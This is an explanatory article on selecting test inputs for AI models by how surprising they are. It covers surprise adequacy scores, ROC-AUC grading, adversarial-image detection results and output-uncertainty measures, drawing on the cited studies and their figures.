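# Surprise-based selection of test inputs for finding unusual behaviour in AI models

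## What test selection is, and what "surprising" can refer to

In software testing, test selection means choosing which inputs to try when there are too many to try them all. For an AI model, the inputs might be prompts for a chatbot or images for a classifier, and a tester runs the chosen few and checks the results. Surprise-based selection scores each input by how unexpected it is, or by how unexpected the model's response to it is, and picks the inputs with the highest scores. Testers hope that failures will be more common among these inputs. But "unexpected" can be defined precisely in several ways, and two methods described as surprise-based can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

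The system under test is the AI model whose behaviour testers examine, and the candidate pool is the set of inputs they choose from. A failure is any response that breaks a requirement, such as a wrong label, a false statement, dangerous instructions, or a refusal where the model should have helped.

### Why testers cannot check everything

Test inputs are usually easy to get. A company that runs a chatbot receives real prompts all day, and a program can write more. Even when a program generates every input, the main cost is labelling them by hand, according to *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). Labelling means establishing the correct answer for an input or, for free text, judging whether the response is acceptable. This work is hard to automate because if a program could supply the right answers, nobody would need the neural network,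 as Byun, Sharma and colleagues explained in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019). Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling a right output from a wrong one. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes machine learning as a particularly bad case of it.

Several annotators typically cross-check each label, and fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. Running a test on a language model has also become more expensive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, note that models spend increasing amounts of computation on each input and that only costly domain experts can grade some tasks.

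A second language model can judge responses for less money, but somewhat less accurately. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared their automated judge of unsafe responses with one human rater, who was also an author, on 200 responses. The two agreed on 80% of them, and the judge missed 24% of the failures that the human marked.

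The problem is worse for rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of prompts with the billions that deployed models process daily. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts has about a 1% chance of showing it at least once, while a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce it about 10,000 times.

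### The selection loop

Most selection methods follow the same steps:

1. The tester assembles a candidate pool.
2. A scoring rule assigns each candidate a number.
3. The tester takes the highest-scoring candidates that the budget allows, or draws candidates at random with odds that rise with the score.
4. The system under test responds to each chosen input, often several times over, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and one prompt can get a good response now and a bad one later.
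5. A person or an automated judge marks each response as a pass or a failure.
6. In adaptive methods, the results change the scores of the remaining candidates, and the tester chooses again.

The last step can change the search considerably. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, score a candidate by its distance from the nearest input already run, to select tests far from earlier ones. In one version they measure the distance only to inputs that passed. New tests can then be close to an earlier failure, where the tester may find more failures of the same kind.

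Whether that is welcome depends on whether the tester counts failure cases or failure modes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines a failure case as one input with one wrong output, and a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a shared cause. Fifty failing prompts may all belong to a single mode, so a method can score well on the number of failures found and still reveal only one problem to the developer.

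Some researchers speak of prioritisation rather than selection. Prioritisation ranks the whole pool, while selection keeps only part of it. Li and colleagues observe that a tester can turn any ranking into a selection by taking inputs from the top until the budget runs out.

### Finding failures and estimating a failure rate

A tester may want to find as many failures as the budget allows, in order to study and repair them, or to estimate the share of all inputs on which the model fails. *Aries* (2022) separates these two aims, which call for different choices of input. For finding failures, *Evaluation and Improvement of Fault Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines the target as the subset of the permitted size on which the model performs worst. Identifying that subset would require labelling the entire pool, so every score is a proxy for it, and random selection is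 the baseline a score has to beat.

Suppose a model fails on 60 of the 1,000 prompts in a pool, and 24 of those failures are among the 100 highest-scoring prompts. A tester who runs only those 100 finds a failure rate of 24%, four times the true rate of 6%. To estimate the true rate, the tester must give every prompt a known, nonzero chance of selection and then correct for the unequal chances. For example, the tester could run 50 prompts chosen at random from the top 100 and 50 from the other 900. On average, the first group would have 12 failures and the second would have 2, a raw rate of 14%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool gives 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 4% = 6%. This correction doesn't work if the tester always takes the top scores, because most of the pool then has no chance of selection.

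Liu and colleagues use groups in this way. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead reweight each chosen input separately. On text-classification tasks, their method typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. That advantage may not carry over to free-text tasks, because separate reweighting did no better than random sampling when Liu and colleagues adapted it to them.

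The two aims also need different amounts of testing. Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of safety tests, to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They measured an unsafe-response rate of 7.50% with 5 responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so the extra responses barely changed the estimate. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Some of that increase could be judge error. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, independently each time, would mark about 14% of safe prompts as failing at least once in 150 responses. Still, more responses should also reveal more real failures, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing 5 trials in a row but only a 22% chance of passing 150.

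### Surprising to whom, relative to what, and when

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, mostly from research on the brain, and all of them depend on what an observer believed beforehand. The paper opens with a snowy street, which would surprise someone who had heard a forecast of sun but not a neighbour who had heard a better forecast. In testing, the observer may be a person, a statistical model or a language model. Calling a test surprising therefore does not specify who or what the observer is, what the observer compares the test with, or whether the surprise score is available before the test is run or only afterwards.

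The simplest measure of surprise is Shannon surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the observer assigned to the event that occurred and ln is the natural logarithm. It is measured in nats. An event with p = 0.5 scores 0.69 nats, one with p = 0.01 scores 4.61, and one the observer was certain would happen scores zero. The logarithm makes the scores of independent events add up, so two independent events with p = 0.01 each have a joint probability of 0.0001 and a joint score of 9.21 nats.

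Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days and uses a language model to answer customers. One prompt in the candidate pool is "I bought a kettle 29 days ago. Can I still send it back?" The model answers no.

The developer, who wrote the returns policy into the model's instructions, had given a refusal a probability of 0.01, so the refusal scores 4.61 nats for the developer. A support agent, who had seen the model miscount days before, had given a refusal a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.69 nats for the agent. The scores differ almost sevenfold for the same prompt and response because the two observers had different expectations.

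Neither number measures how unusual the prompt itself is. The prompt is very ordinary compared with last year's customer messages, so it would get a low score for distance from them. But it is unlike any of the tests run so far, if those all concerned late deliveries. This second comparison measures novelty, meaning how much an input or response differs from those already seen, regardless of what anyone predicted. A tester who ranks by distance from customer messages would skip the kettle prompt, while one who ranks by novelty would run it.

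The developer and the agent can calculate their Shannon surprise only after the model answers. Before that, each can calculate only the surprise they should expect on average, called entropy, by weighting the surprise of each possible answer by its probability. The developer expects 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.06 nats. The agent expects 0.69 nats, because both answers would be equally surprising. So the agent has more reason to run the test, even though the developer is more surprised by the result.

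When a score is computed also determines how much work it can save. A score computed from the prompt alone can save the tester from both running the model and judging its response. A score that needs the response, such as a measure of how far ten answers to the same prompt disagree, can save only the judging. A score that depends on the verdict comes too late to save any work on that test, but it can help the tester choose the next one. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed *Clotho*, a selection method for language models, to rank prompts before the model generates any output.

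A weakness of Shannon surprise for testing is that an output can score high without teaching the tester anything. Suppose the shop instructs its model to open each chat with one of 100 greetings, picked at random. Every greeting then scores 4.61 nats, as much as the wrongful refusal did for the developer, but a tester who knew of the instruction learns nothing from any of them. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes this as conflating probability with knowledge gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their example of the snowy morning, where the snow may be surprising because a prediction turned out wrong or because one's trust in the forecast has to change. Bayesian surprise captures the change of trust, since it measures how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs.

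### Activations, density and adversarial examples

The observer can also be a statistical model of the internal computations of the system under test. A neural network processes an input through successive layers of units, each of which computes a number called its activation. The list of a layer's activations for a given input is the input's activation trace. Surprise adequacy is a family of scores that measure how far this trace is from the traces of the training data. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and the list of numbers a layer computes for one token is a hidden state. The hidden state at a prompt's last token depends on the whole prompt, so it can serve as a summary of the prompt before the model generates any text.

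To measure how unusual a trace is, a tester needs a reference set to compare it with, and often an estimate of probability density, which describes how closely packed the reference points are around a given point. Li and colleagues estimate density from nearest neighbours. They find the distance r from the given point to the k-th nearest of n reference points, and divide k/n by the volume within that distance. For example, with 1,000 reference points on a line, if the tenth nearest is 0.05 away, the interval has length 0.1 and the density is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. If the tenth nearest is 0.5 away, the density is only 0.01. Distance has a much larger effect in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling it divides the density by 1,024. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so −ln of a density can be negative, but this doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, which depends only on the order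 of the values.

Low density is one of several signs of trouble. An input can also sit among familiar data but close to the border between two classes, where the model's output probabilities are nearly tied. Li and colleagues call the border case "ambiguity" and the low-density case "atypicality", and they argue that a score built for one tends to overlook the other. Scores based on the model's output probabilities mainly catch ambiguity, and they are known to miss adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that the model's answer changes but the right answer stays the same. Byun and colleagues give the example of a picture that looks like an ostrich to any person but that a classifier labels a panda with 99% confidence.

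Adversarial examples are easy to produce in large numbers, and experiments often use them as a source of failures, which can make a score look more effective than it is on real images. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) found in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* that scores based on the model's uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.4 with misclassification on real images, and about 0.6 on a mix of real and adversarial images.

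### Grading a score with ROC-AUC

To compare scores, researchers label a whole pool of inputs and check how well each score ranks failing inputs above passing ones. The usual measure is ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn failing input scores higher than a randomly drawn passing one, with ties counting half. Suppose two failing inputs score 9 and 4, and three passing inputs score 5, 3 and 1. The failing input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

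*Clotho* reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.716 across eight tasks and three open models, using labels for about 5% of the inputs. This means that in roughly 72 of every 100 pairs of one failing and one passing input, the failing input ranked higher. ROC-AUC covers the entire ranking, but a tester with a small budget sees only the top of it, where two scores with the same ROC-AUC can differ widely. Yoon and colleagues also counted failures at the top directly. When they used the method to rank tests for proprietary models, the top 100 inputs contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in a random 100, though most of the top 100 still passed.

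## Surprise as distance from the training data

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed comparing an input's activation trace with those of the training data, both for image classifiers and for networks that steer cars. They expected a network to make more mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, and they wanted a number that testers could use to identify those inputs.

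Earlier measures mostly counted units. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's units that a test set pushes above some activation level. Such a count can describe a whole test set, but it's a poor way to judge a single input, because some inputs naturally activate more units than others. Surprise adequacy gives each input a score, so a tester can use it to rank candidate inputs.

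### Recording and comparing traces

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. The tester runs the training inputs through the finished network and stores the activation trace of each, usually from one chosen layer.
2. The tester groups these traces by the class that the network assigned to each input.
3. The tester runs a new input and records its trace and its predicted class.
4. A formula compares the new trace with the stored ones and returns a number, which is higher for less familiar inputs.

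The grouping matters because an input can be ordinary overall but unusual for its predicted class. If a network labels a picture of a dog as a cat, the picture's trace may resemble thousands of training traces, but most of those will come from pictures of dogs. The trace stands out when it is compared only with the traces of cat pictures.

The surprise score can be computed without labelling the new input, but the network still has to be run on that input.

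### LSA, the likelihood-based score

LSA is the negative logarithm of an estimated density:

LSA(x) = −ln f(x), where f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

Here a(x) is the trace of the new input, K is a bell curve, and the sum runs over the n stored traces of the input's predicted class. This method, kernel density estimation, places a bell curve on every stored trace and estimates the density at the new trace by averaging the curves' heights there.

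Suppose the layer has only one unit, and three training inputs of the class gave it activations of 1, 2 and 3. If each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a new input with activation 2 has a density of (0.242 + 0.399 + 0.242) / 3 = 0.294 and an LSA of 1.22. An input with activation 6 has a density of 0.0015 and an LSA of 6.49.

The width of the curves, known as the bandwidth, strongly affects these scores. If the standard deviation is 2, the scores become 1.69 and 3.40, and the gap between them shrinks from 5.3 to 1.7. The order stays the same in this small example, but it can change when there are many units and the traces are unevenly spread. Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth with Scott's rule, a standard formula based on the number of traces, the number of units and the spread of the data.

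Computing LSA over all units failed for lack of numerical precision, so they used one layer at a time and dropped any unit whose activation variance across the training data was below 0.00001.

### DSA, the distance-based score

DSA needs no density estimate. The tester finds the stored trace nearest to the new one among those of the same predicted class, and calls the distance between them dist_a. Starting from that stored trace, the tester then finds the nearest trace of any other class, at a distance dist_b. The score is the ratio:

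DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

Kim and colleagues designed the ratio to pick out inputs near the borders between classes, which they considered more surprising and more valuable as tests. However, the ratio does not measure closeness to a border very directly.

In a layer with two units, each trace is a point on a plane. Suppose each class has one training trace, with class 1 at (0,0) and class 2 at (4,0). The network assigns two new inputs to class 1, with traces at (3,0) and (0,3). Both are 3 away from the class 1 trace, which is 4 away from the class 2 trace, so both have a DSA of 3/4 = 0.75. But (3,0) is only 1 away from the class 2 trace, while (0,3) is 5 away.

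So an input right beside another class, such as (3,0), gets the same score as an input far from everything, such as (0,3). Li and colleagues would call these two cases ambiguity and atypicality, and a developer would probably respond to them differently. The first input may be a class 2 object that the network has misclassified, while the second may be something the training data never covered. Every point on the circle of radius 3 around (0,0) scores 0.75 if the network assigns it to class 1.

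This happens because dist_b is measured from the training trace, not from the new input. Dividing dist_a by the distance from the new input to class 2 would instead give scores of 3/1 = 3 and 3/5 = 0.6. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that there were several ways to formalise the comparison and said they had picked a simple one.

The predicted class also has a large effect on the DSA. If the network had assigned (3,0) to class 2, the nearest trace of the same class would be 1 away and the DSA would be 1/4 = 0.25. The DSA is therefore low when the predicted class matches the class of the nearest training data and higher when it doesn't, which makes it useful for finding mistakes.

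A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, so it has no dist_b. According to the same paper, distance to a single training trace would not be a good replacement, because a trace can be far from one training trace and still lie in a crowded region. The paper therefore uses only LSA for the driving models.

### The Mahalanobis variant

LSA compares each new trace with every stored trace of its class, which is slow when there are many of them. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* with a network from Hyundai that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road. Each pixel has its own trace, so a single output image of 512 by 336 pixels has 172,032 traces. Labelling such images means colouring in their regions by hand. From the prices of a commercial labelling service, the researchers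 estimated that labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600.

Their solution was to summarise the stored traces of each class by a mean μ and a covariance matrix S, which records how much each unit varies and which units vary together:

MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

Mahalanobis distance based surprise adequacy (MDSA) measures how far the new trace is from the centre of the class, relative to how much the class normally varies in that direction. The tester computes the mean μ and the inverse covariance matrix S⁻¹ once, and each new input then takes only a few matrix operations.

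Suppose that class 1 now has many training traces centred on (0,0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation. The input at (3,0) is one standard deviation from the centre and scores 1, while the input at (0,3) is three standard deviations from the centre and scores 3. MDSA therefore separates the two inputs, which DSA could not do. But MDSA ignores class 2, so it gives the input at (3,0) a low score even though that input is right beside class 2.

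A single mean can also misrepresent a class whose traces form several clusters. If half the traces are at −5 and the other half at 5, the mean is 0. A new trace at 0 gets an MDSA of zero, the lowest possible, although every training trace is 5 away. LSA with narrow bell curves would give it a high score.

*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), an extended version of the 2018 paper, compared all three scores. Its formula for MDSA has the covariance matrix where the inverse belongs. Implemented as printed, the formula would give 9 for (3,0) and 3 for (0,3), which reverses their order. This is probably a misprint, since the article's estimate of the computation required includes inverting the matrix.

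MDSA was much faster than DSA and LSA on small networks. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, scoring 26,032 test images took about 1,805 seconds with DSA, 325 with LSA and 16 with MDSA. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, MDSA was only slightly faster than LSA (4.3 hours versus 4.5), because most of the time went into running the training images through the network to get their traces.

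A tester can shorten that step by using only a sample of the training data. With a random tenth of the data, the computation ran about five times faster on average, and the ranking of inputs usually changed little except on datasets with many classes. For MDSA on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the rank correlation between the scores from the sample and those from the full data was only 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. On ImageNet it was 0.75. The low correlation on CIFAR-100 may arise because a tenth of its training set leaves about 50 traces per class, too few to determine a covariance matrix for a layer of 64 units.

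Kim and colleagues recommended MDSA as the default because it takes the least computation, but the three scores can rank the same inputs differently. On most of the datasets, their rankings had correlations between 0.67 and 0.94. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, LSA and MDSA agreed well (0.85), but DSA had a correlation of only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA. Two testers who both ranked the CIFAR-10 images by "surprise adequacy" could therefore have labelled very different images.

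### Surprise coverage and the upper bound

A tester who always picks the inputs with the highest surprise scores may select ones that are irrelevant to the network's task. A picture of a traffic sign would score high for a classifier of animal photos, but misclassifying it would hardly matter. Kim and colleagues therefore argued that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", and that a test set should range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

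Surprise coverage measures this range. The tester picks an upper bound U, divides the scores from 0 to U into n equal intervals called buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. For example, if U = 2 and n = 4, each bucket is 0.5 wide. Four inputs with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.8 fall into three of the four buckets, so coverage is 75%. The inputs at 0.2 and 0.3 share a bucket, so dropping one of them would not reduce coverage. An input with a score above 2 would not increase coverage.

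Coverage depends heavily on U. If U were 4 in this example, the same inputs would fill only two of the four buckets, and coverage would fall to 50%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) chose U by hand for each network. For LSA they used 2,000 on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), 100 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on one of the driving models. They also mention in the notes to their published code that coverage may vary with the upper bound. The method offers no way to find the point at which inputs become too surprising to be relevant, so the tester has to judge where to set the limit.

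The lower end of the range was also a problem, because LSA can be negative and the 2018 definition has no buckets below zero. The 2023 article added an adjustable lower bound. For the driving model whose LSA range had been 0 to 5, the new range was −70 to 0, so the two do not overlap.

In the 2018 experiments, adding adversarial images to the MNIST test set raised surprise coverage much more than neuron coverage. The 10,000 normal test images filled 29.5% of 1,000 LSA buckets, and adding 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attacks raised this to 62%. Neuron coverage rose from 42.7% to 45.5% on the same images. The experiments did not measure whether a test set with higher surprise coverage reveals more kinds of failure.

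### Accuracy on surprising images

The 2018 experiments used four networks that are small by today's standards. Two were classifiers, one with 99.31% accuracy on MNIST and one with 82.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other two, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, predict steering wheel angles from camera images.

For the classifiers, Kim and colleagues sorted the normal test images by surprise score and measured accuracy on growing sets of them. One set started with the least surprising images, another started with the most surprising, and others grew at random. Accuracy was lower in the sets that started with the most surprising images. On MNIST, this result is based on only 69 errors in 10,000 images, because the network was 99.31% accurate. The CIFAR-10 result is better supported because that network got about 1,770 images wrong.

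The evidence for driving was much weaker. The authors showed examples with low, medium and high LSA from a set of images that a program had rotated, blurred or otherwise altered for Chauffeur. The high-scoring images were harder for a person to make out, but the authors did not report whether steering errors grew with LSA. In the 2023 article, some barely distorted images for Dave-2 scored high, apparently because they had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. Such images are unfamiliar to the network but not necessarily difficult for it.

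The same article also found the drop in accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Other groups have since run their own comparisons, and the scores are still used as baselines. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) tested a new method against ten others, including all three scores.

### Detecting adversarial images, layer by layer

The authors also tested whether surprise could distinguish adversarial images from normal ones. They used five methods of making adversarial images, known as attacks. These were FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and C&W (Carlini and Wagner). For each attack, they trained a simple classifier on the surprise scores of 1,000 normal and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 of each.

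With DSA computed over all units, the ROC-AUC was between 97% and 99% on MNIST and between 72% and 93% on CIFAR-10. When they computed the scores from single layers, the choice of layer turned out to matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues obtained these values for MNIST:

| Attack | LSA, first activation layer | LSA, last hidden layer | DSA, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.00% | 93.29% | 98.45% |
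| BIM-A | 99.94% | 81.70% | 99.43% |
| BIM-B | 100.00% | 86.73% | 97.40% |
| JSMA | 98.17% | 94.45% | 97.07% |
| C&W | 99.48% | 37.96% | 99.10% |

A ROC-AUC below 50% means that the ranking is worse than random. At the last hidden layer, the C&W images tended to have a lower LSA than normal images, so a tester who labelled the most surprising images first would have reached most of the C&W images late. Reversing the ranking would raise the value to 62%, but it would spoil detection of the other four attacks. DSA did not have this problem at the same layer.

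This result is also sensitive to a seemingly minor setting, the filter that drops units with little variation. In 2023, Kim and colleagues varied this filter while testing LSA on the last hidden layer of a similar MNIST network. For C&W, the ROC-AUC was 33.64% with 120 of the 128 units, 64.45% with 111 units and 68.88% with all 128. Starting from 120 units, adding eight nearly constant units or removing nine was enough to reverse the ranking.

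On CIFAR-10, the best layer depended on the attack. LSA at one of the later layers detected BIM-B almost perfectly (99.77%), but at the same layer it was close to guessing for BIM-A (51.86%). A tester who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect therefore has no basis for choosing the layer. Researchers had earlier assumed that the last hidden layer is the most informative. The 2018 paper concluded that DSA benefits from deeper layers, but its authors dropped that conclusion in 2023, after the last layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 cases. Of the 736 combinations of network, score, layer and attack that they tried, 15 had a ROC-AUC below 50%.

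All these numbers concern deliberate manipulation. Ma and colleagues' results on uncertainty scores suggest that ordinary mistakes may be harder to detect.

### The retraining test

The best-known result from the 2018 paper is a 77.5% improvement in accuracy through retraining. To test whether surprise can help developers choose extra training data, the authors defined four score ranges for adversarial images, each starting at zero and covering a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the range up to U. From each range they drew 100 images at random, trained the network on them for five more passes, and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images from the same attack. They repeated this 20 times, and expected images from the wider ranges to improve accuracy more.

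The 77.5% is the relative gain in accuracy between two retrained networks on MNIST, with DSA as the score and FGSM as the attack. In the results table, accuracy on the FGSM images was 11.65% before retraining, 15.60% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter of the range, and 27.69% after retraining on images from the whole range. The difference between the two retrained networks is about 12 percentage points, which is 77.5% of 15.60%.

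The preprint's text gives 28.69% where its table gives 27.69%. The figure in the text is most likely a misprint, because a rise from 15.60% to 28.69% would be a gain of 84%, not the 77.5% that the text reports. The abstract of the published conference version, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), also gives 77.5%.

The result is weak evidence for selecting by surprise. Drawing images at random from the whole range is nearly the same as ignoring surprise, since it excludes only images above the upper bound. For this attack, training only on the least surprising images worked worse than training on a random mixture. The developers did not compare random choice with taking the most surprising images, or with taking an equal number from each bucket.

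The pattern was also inconsistent. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations, but never for Dave-2. On the same network and attack, but with LSA instead of DSA, the whole range did worse (23.70%) than the lowest quarter (25.81%).

When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 2023 article, the MNIST comparison gave 24.57% for the lowest quarter and 28.86% for the whole range, a relative gain of about 17%. The whole range was best in 39 of 66 configurations, this time including all those for Dave-2, but the differences were mostly small. On CIFAR-100, retraining lowered accuracy against one attack from 44% to about 40%, whichever range the images came from. The authors now cautioned against guiding retraining by surprise alone, reasoning that an unfamiliar input is probably absent from the training data but is not necessarily the most useful one to add.

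### What the tester has to assume

All three scores require access to the network's internal activations, so they cannot be computed for models available only through an interface that returns outputs. They also require the training data or a representative sample of it. Testers of language models usually have neither, so they have to measure unfamiliarity against some other reference set.

DSA also requires classes. It doesn't need human labels, because the published formula groups the training inputs by the network's own predictions. As a result, a training image that the network misclassifies counts as a familiar example of the wrong class.

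Another assumption is that distances between traces are meaningful. Many networks would compute the same outputs if one unit's activations were ten times larger and the next layer's weights for that unit were ten times smaller. If the second unit in the two-dimensional example were rescaled this way, the trace at (0,3) would move to (0,30) and its DSA would rise from 0.75 to 7.5. The DSA of the input at (3,0) would stay at 0.75, and the network would behave as before. MDSA avoids this particular problem because the covariance matrix would grow along with the activations.

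Low surprise is reassuring only if the network learned the right answers from the training data. If many training images carry the same wrong label, new images like them will produce familiar traces and low scores, and the network will get them wrong. A tester who works down from the highest scores will reach these failures last.

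## Do unfamiliar inputs fail more often?

Testers who choose inputs by their distance from the training data rely on three premises:

1. Models make more mistakes on inputs that are unlike their training data.
2. Surprise adequacy measures how unlike the training data an input is.
3. The mistakes that testers find this way are worth finding.

Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, because each image has one right label and mistakes are easy to count.

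Even if all three premises are true, distance can be a poor way to choose tests. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of the 100 unfamiliar images in a pool and 5% of the 900 familiar ones. Its failure rate is four times as high on the unfamiliar images, but they account for only 20 of the 65 failures. Suppose also that 32 of the other 45 failures are among 80 familiar images for which the model gives two classes nearly equal probabilities. A tester who can label only 80 images would find 32 failures by labelling those, but only about 16 by labelling unfamiliar ones. So a tester also has to compare distance with the main alternative, the uncertainty in the model's own output.

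### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Networks often do worse on data from a new source. Byun and colleagues trained four networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST in a compatible format. Accuracy ranged from 97.7% to 99.2% on held-out MNIST images and from 72.9% to 95.7% on EMNIST, so the drop varied widely between networks.

That result compares whole datasets, but a tester needs to know which images within a pool will fail. Kim and colleagues concluded in 2023 that an input's surprise can be a "reliable predictor" of whether the model gets it right, but in 2019 Ma and colleagues found almost no relationship. They tested a CIFAR-10 network and a Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) network, each about 92% to 93% accurate, on ordinary test images. Across three measures of correlation, the absolute correlation between misclassification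 and either LSA or DSA was never above 0.08. For scores based on the model's uncertainty, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.49.

Ma and colleagues may have tested slightly different scores from the original LSA and DSA, however. Their printed formula for LSA compares an input with the whole training set instead of only its predicted class, and it omits the negative logarithm. Omitting the logarithm would reverse the ranking without weakening the relationship, but ignoring the predicted class could weaken it. Their formula for DSA divides by the distance from the new input to the nearest trace of another class, whereas the original measures that distance from a training trace.

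Byun and colleagues, who used the original DSA formula, got a much better result. They ranked the EMNIST images by each score and tracked how quickly the failures turned up, with 100 for a perfect ranking:

| Network | Accuracy on EMNIST | DSA, last layer | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| B | 89.7% | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| C | 86.1% | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| D | 72.9% | 88.1 | 87.9 |

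DSA and output entropy were practically equal. Both became less effective as the network's accuracy fell. The decline is larger than it looks in the table, because a random order would score about 51 for network A but 58 for network D. When more inputs fail, it is easier to find some early.

The two studies used different formulas and different data. Ma and colleagues drew their test images from the same collections as the training images, while Byun and colleagues used a new collection, where unfamiliarity could have a larger effect. Neither study can show whether the formulas or the data explain the difference in results. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good when the data come from a new source, but mixed when the pool closely resembles the training data.

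### What surprise adequacy detects

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, tested whether the scores pick out unfamiliar inputs. They trained the same MNIST network 100 times from different random starting points. For each copy, they measured how well LSA and DSA separated normal test images from two altered sets. One set contained adversarial images made with FGSM, and the other contained images with more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast or extra marks.

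On average, DSA had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 for the adversarial images and 0.84 for the corrupted ones. LSA's averages were 0.92 and 0.78. Weiss and colleagues considered this consistent with the 2018 results, and it supports the second premise, at least for MNIST. But they tested how well the scores detected altered images, not misread ones. A smudged 7 that ranks above the normal images raises the ROC-AUC even if the network still reads it as a 7, in which case labelling it would not help a tester find a failure.

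The results also varied between the 100 copies of the network, even though all had the same design and training data. For adversarial images, LSA's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, while DSA's varied by only 0.023. The results table gives DSA a minimum of 0.046, which must be a misprint because it doesn't fit that range and the maximum of 0.988. The bandwidth of LSA's bell curves affected both its average performance and its stability. Scott's rule, the default, did well on both.

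Weiss and colleagues recommended computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. This suits a researcher evaluating the method, but it is less useful to someone testing one finished model, because the average describes a family of similar networks rather than the one customers will use.

They also looked for ways to reduce the computation the scores require. With a random third of the training data, DSA lost less than 1% of its ability to detect adversarial images, and LSA still performed well with half the data. They also tried two more elaborate ways of choosing the sample. One kept only the least surprising training images of each class, to exclude mislabelled or odd ones, because one odd image can make everything near it count as familiar under DSA. The other dropped near-duplicates. Neither had a clear advantage over random sampling, which was slightly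 better for corrupted images. MNIST is an unusually clean dataset, though, so removing odd images could help more on other datasets.

### Scores from the output probabilities

A classifier normally ends with a function called softmax, which turns a raw score for each class into a probability. Testers can measure the model's uncertainty directly from these probabilities, without the training data or the network's internal activations. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues and Byun and colleagues describe four common scores:

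- **Entropy** is −Σ p ln p, the average Shannon surprise of the model's own prediction.
- **DeepGini** is 1 − Σ p², the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would differ.
- **Vanilla softmax** is 1 minus the highest probability.
- **Margin** is the highest probability minus the second highest. Here a low value means high uncertainty.

These scores can disagree about which input is more uncertain:

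| Probabilities of three classes | Entropy | DeepGini | Vanilla softmax | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.985 |

Entropy and DeepGini rank the second input higher because its probability is spread over three classes, while vanilla softmax and margin rank the first input higher because its top two classes are tied. The choice of score seems to matter little in practice. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, a large comparison by Weiss and Tonella, found that DeepGini did not consistently beat vanilla softmax.

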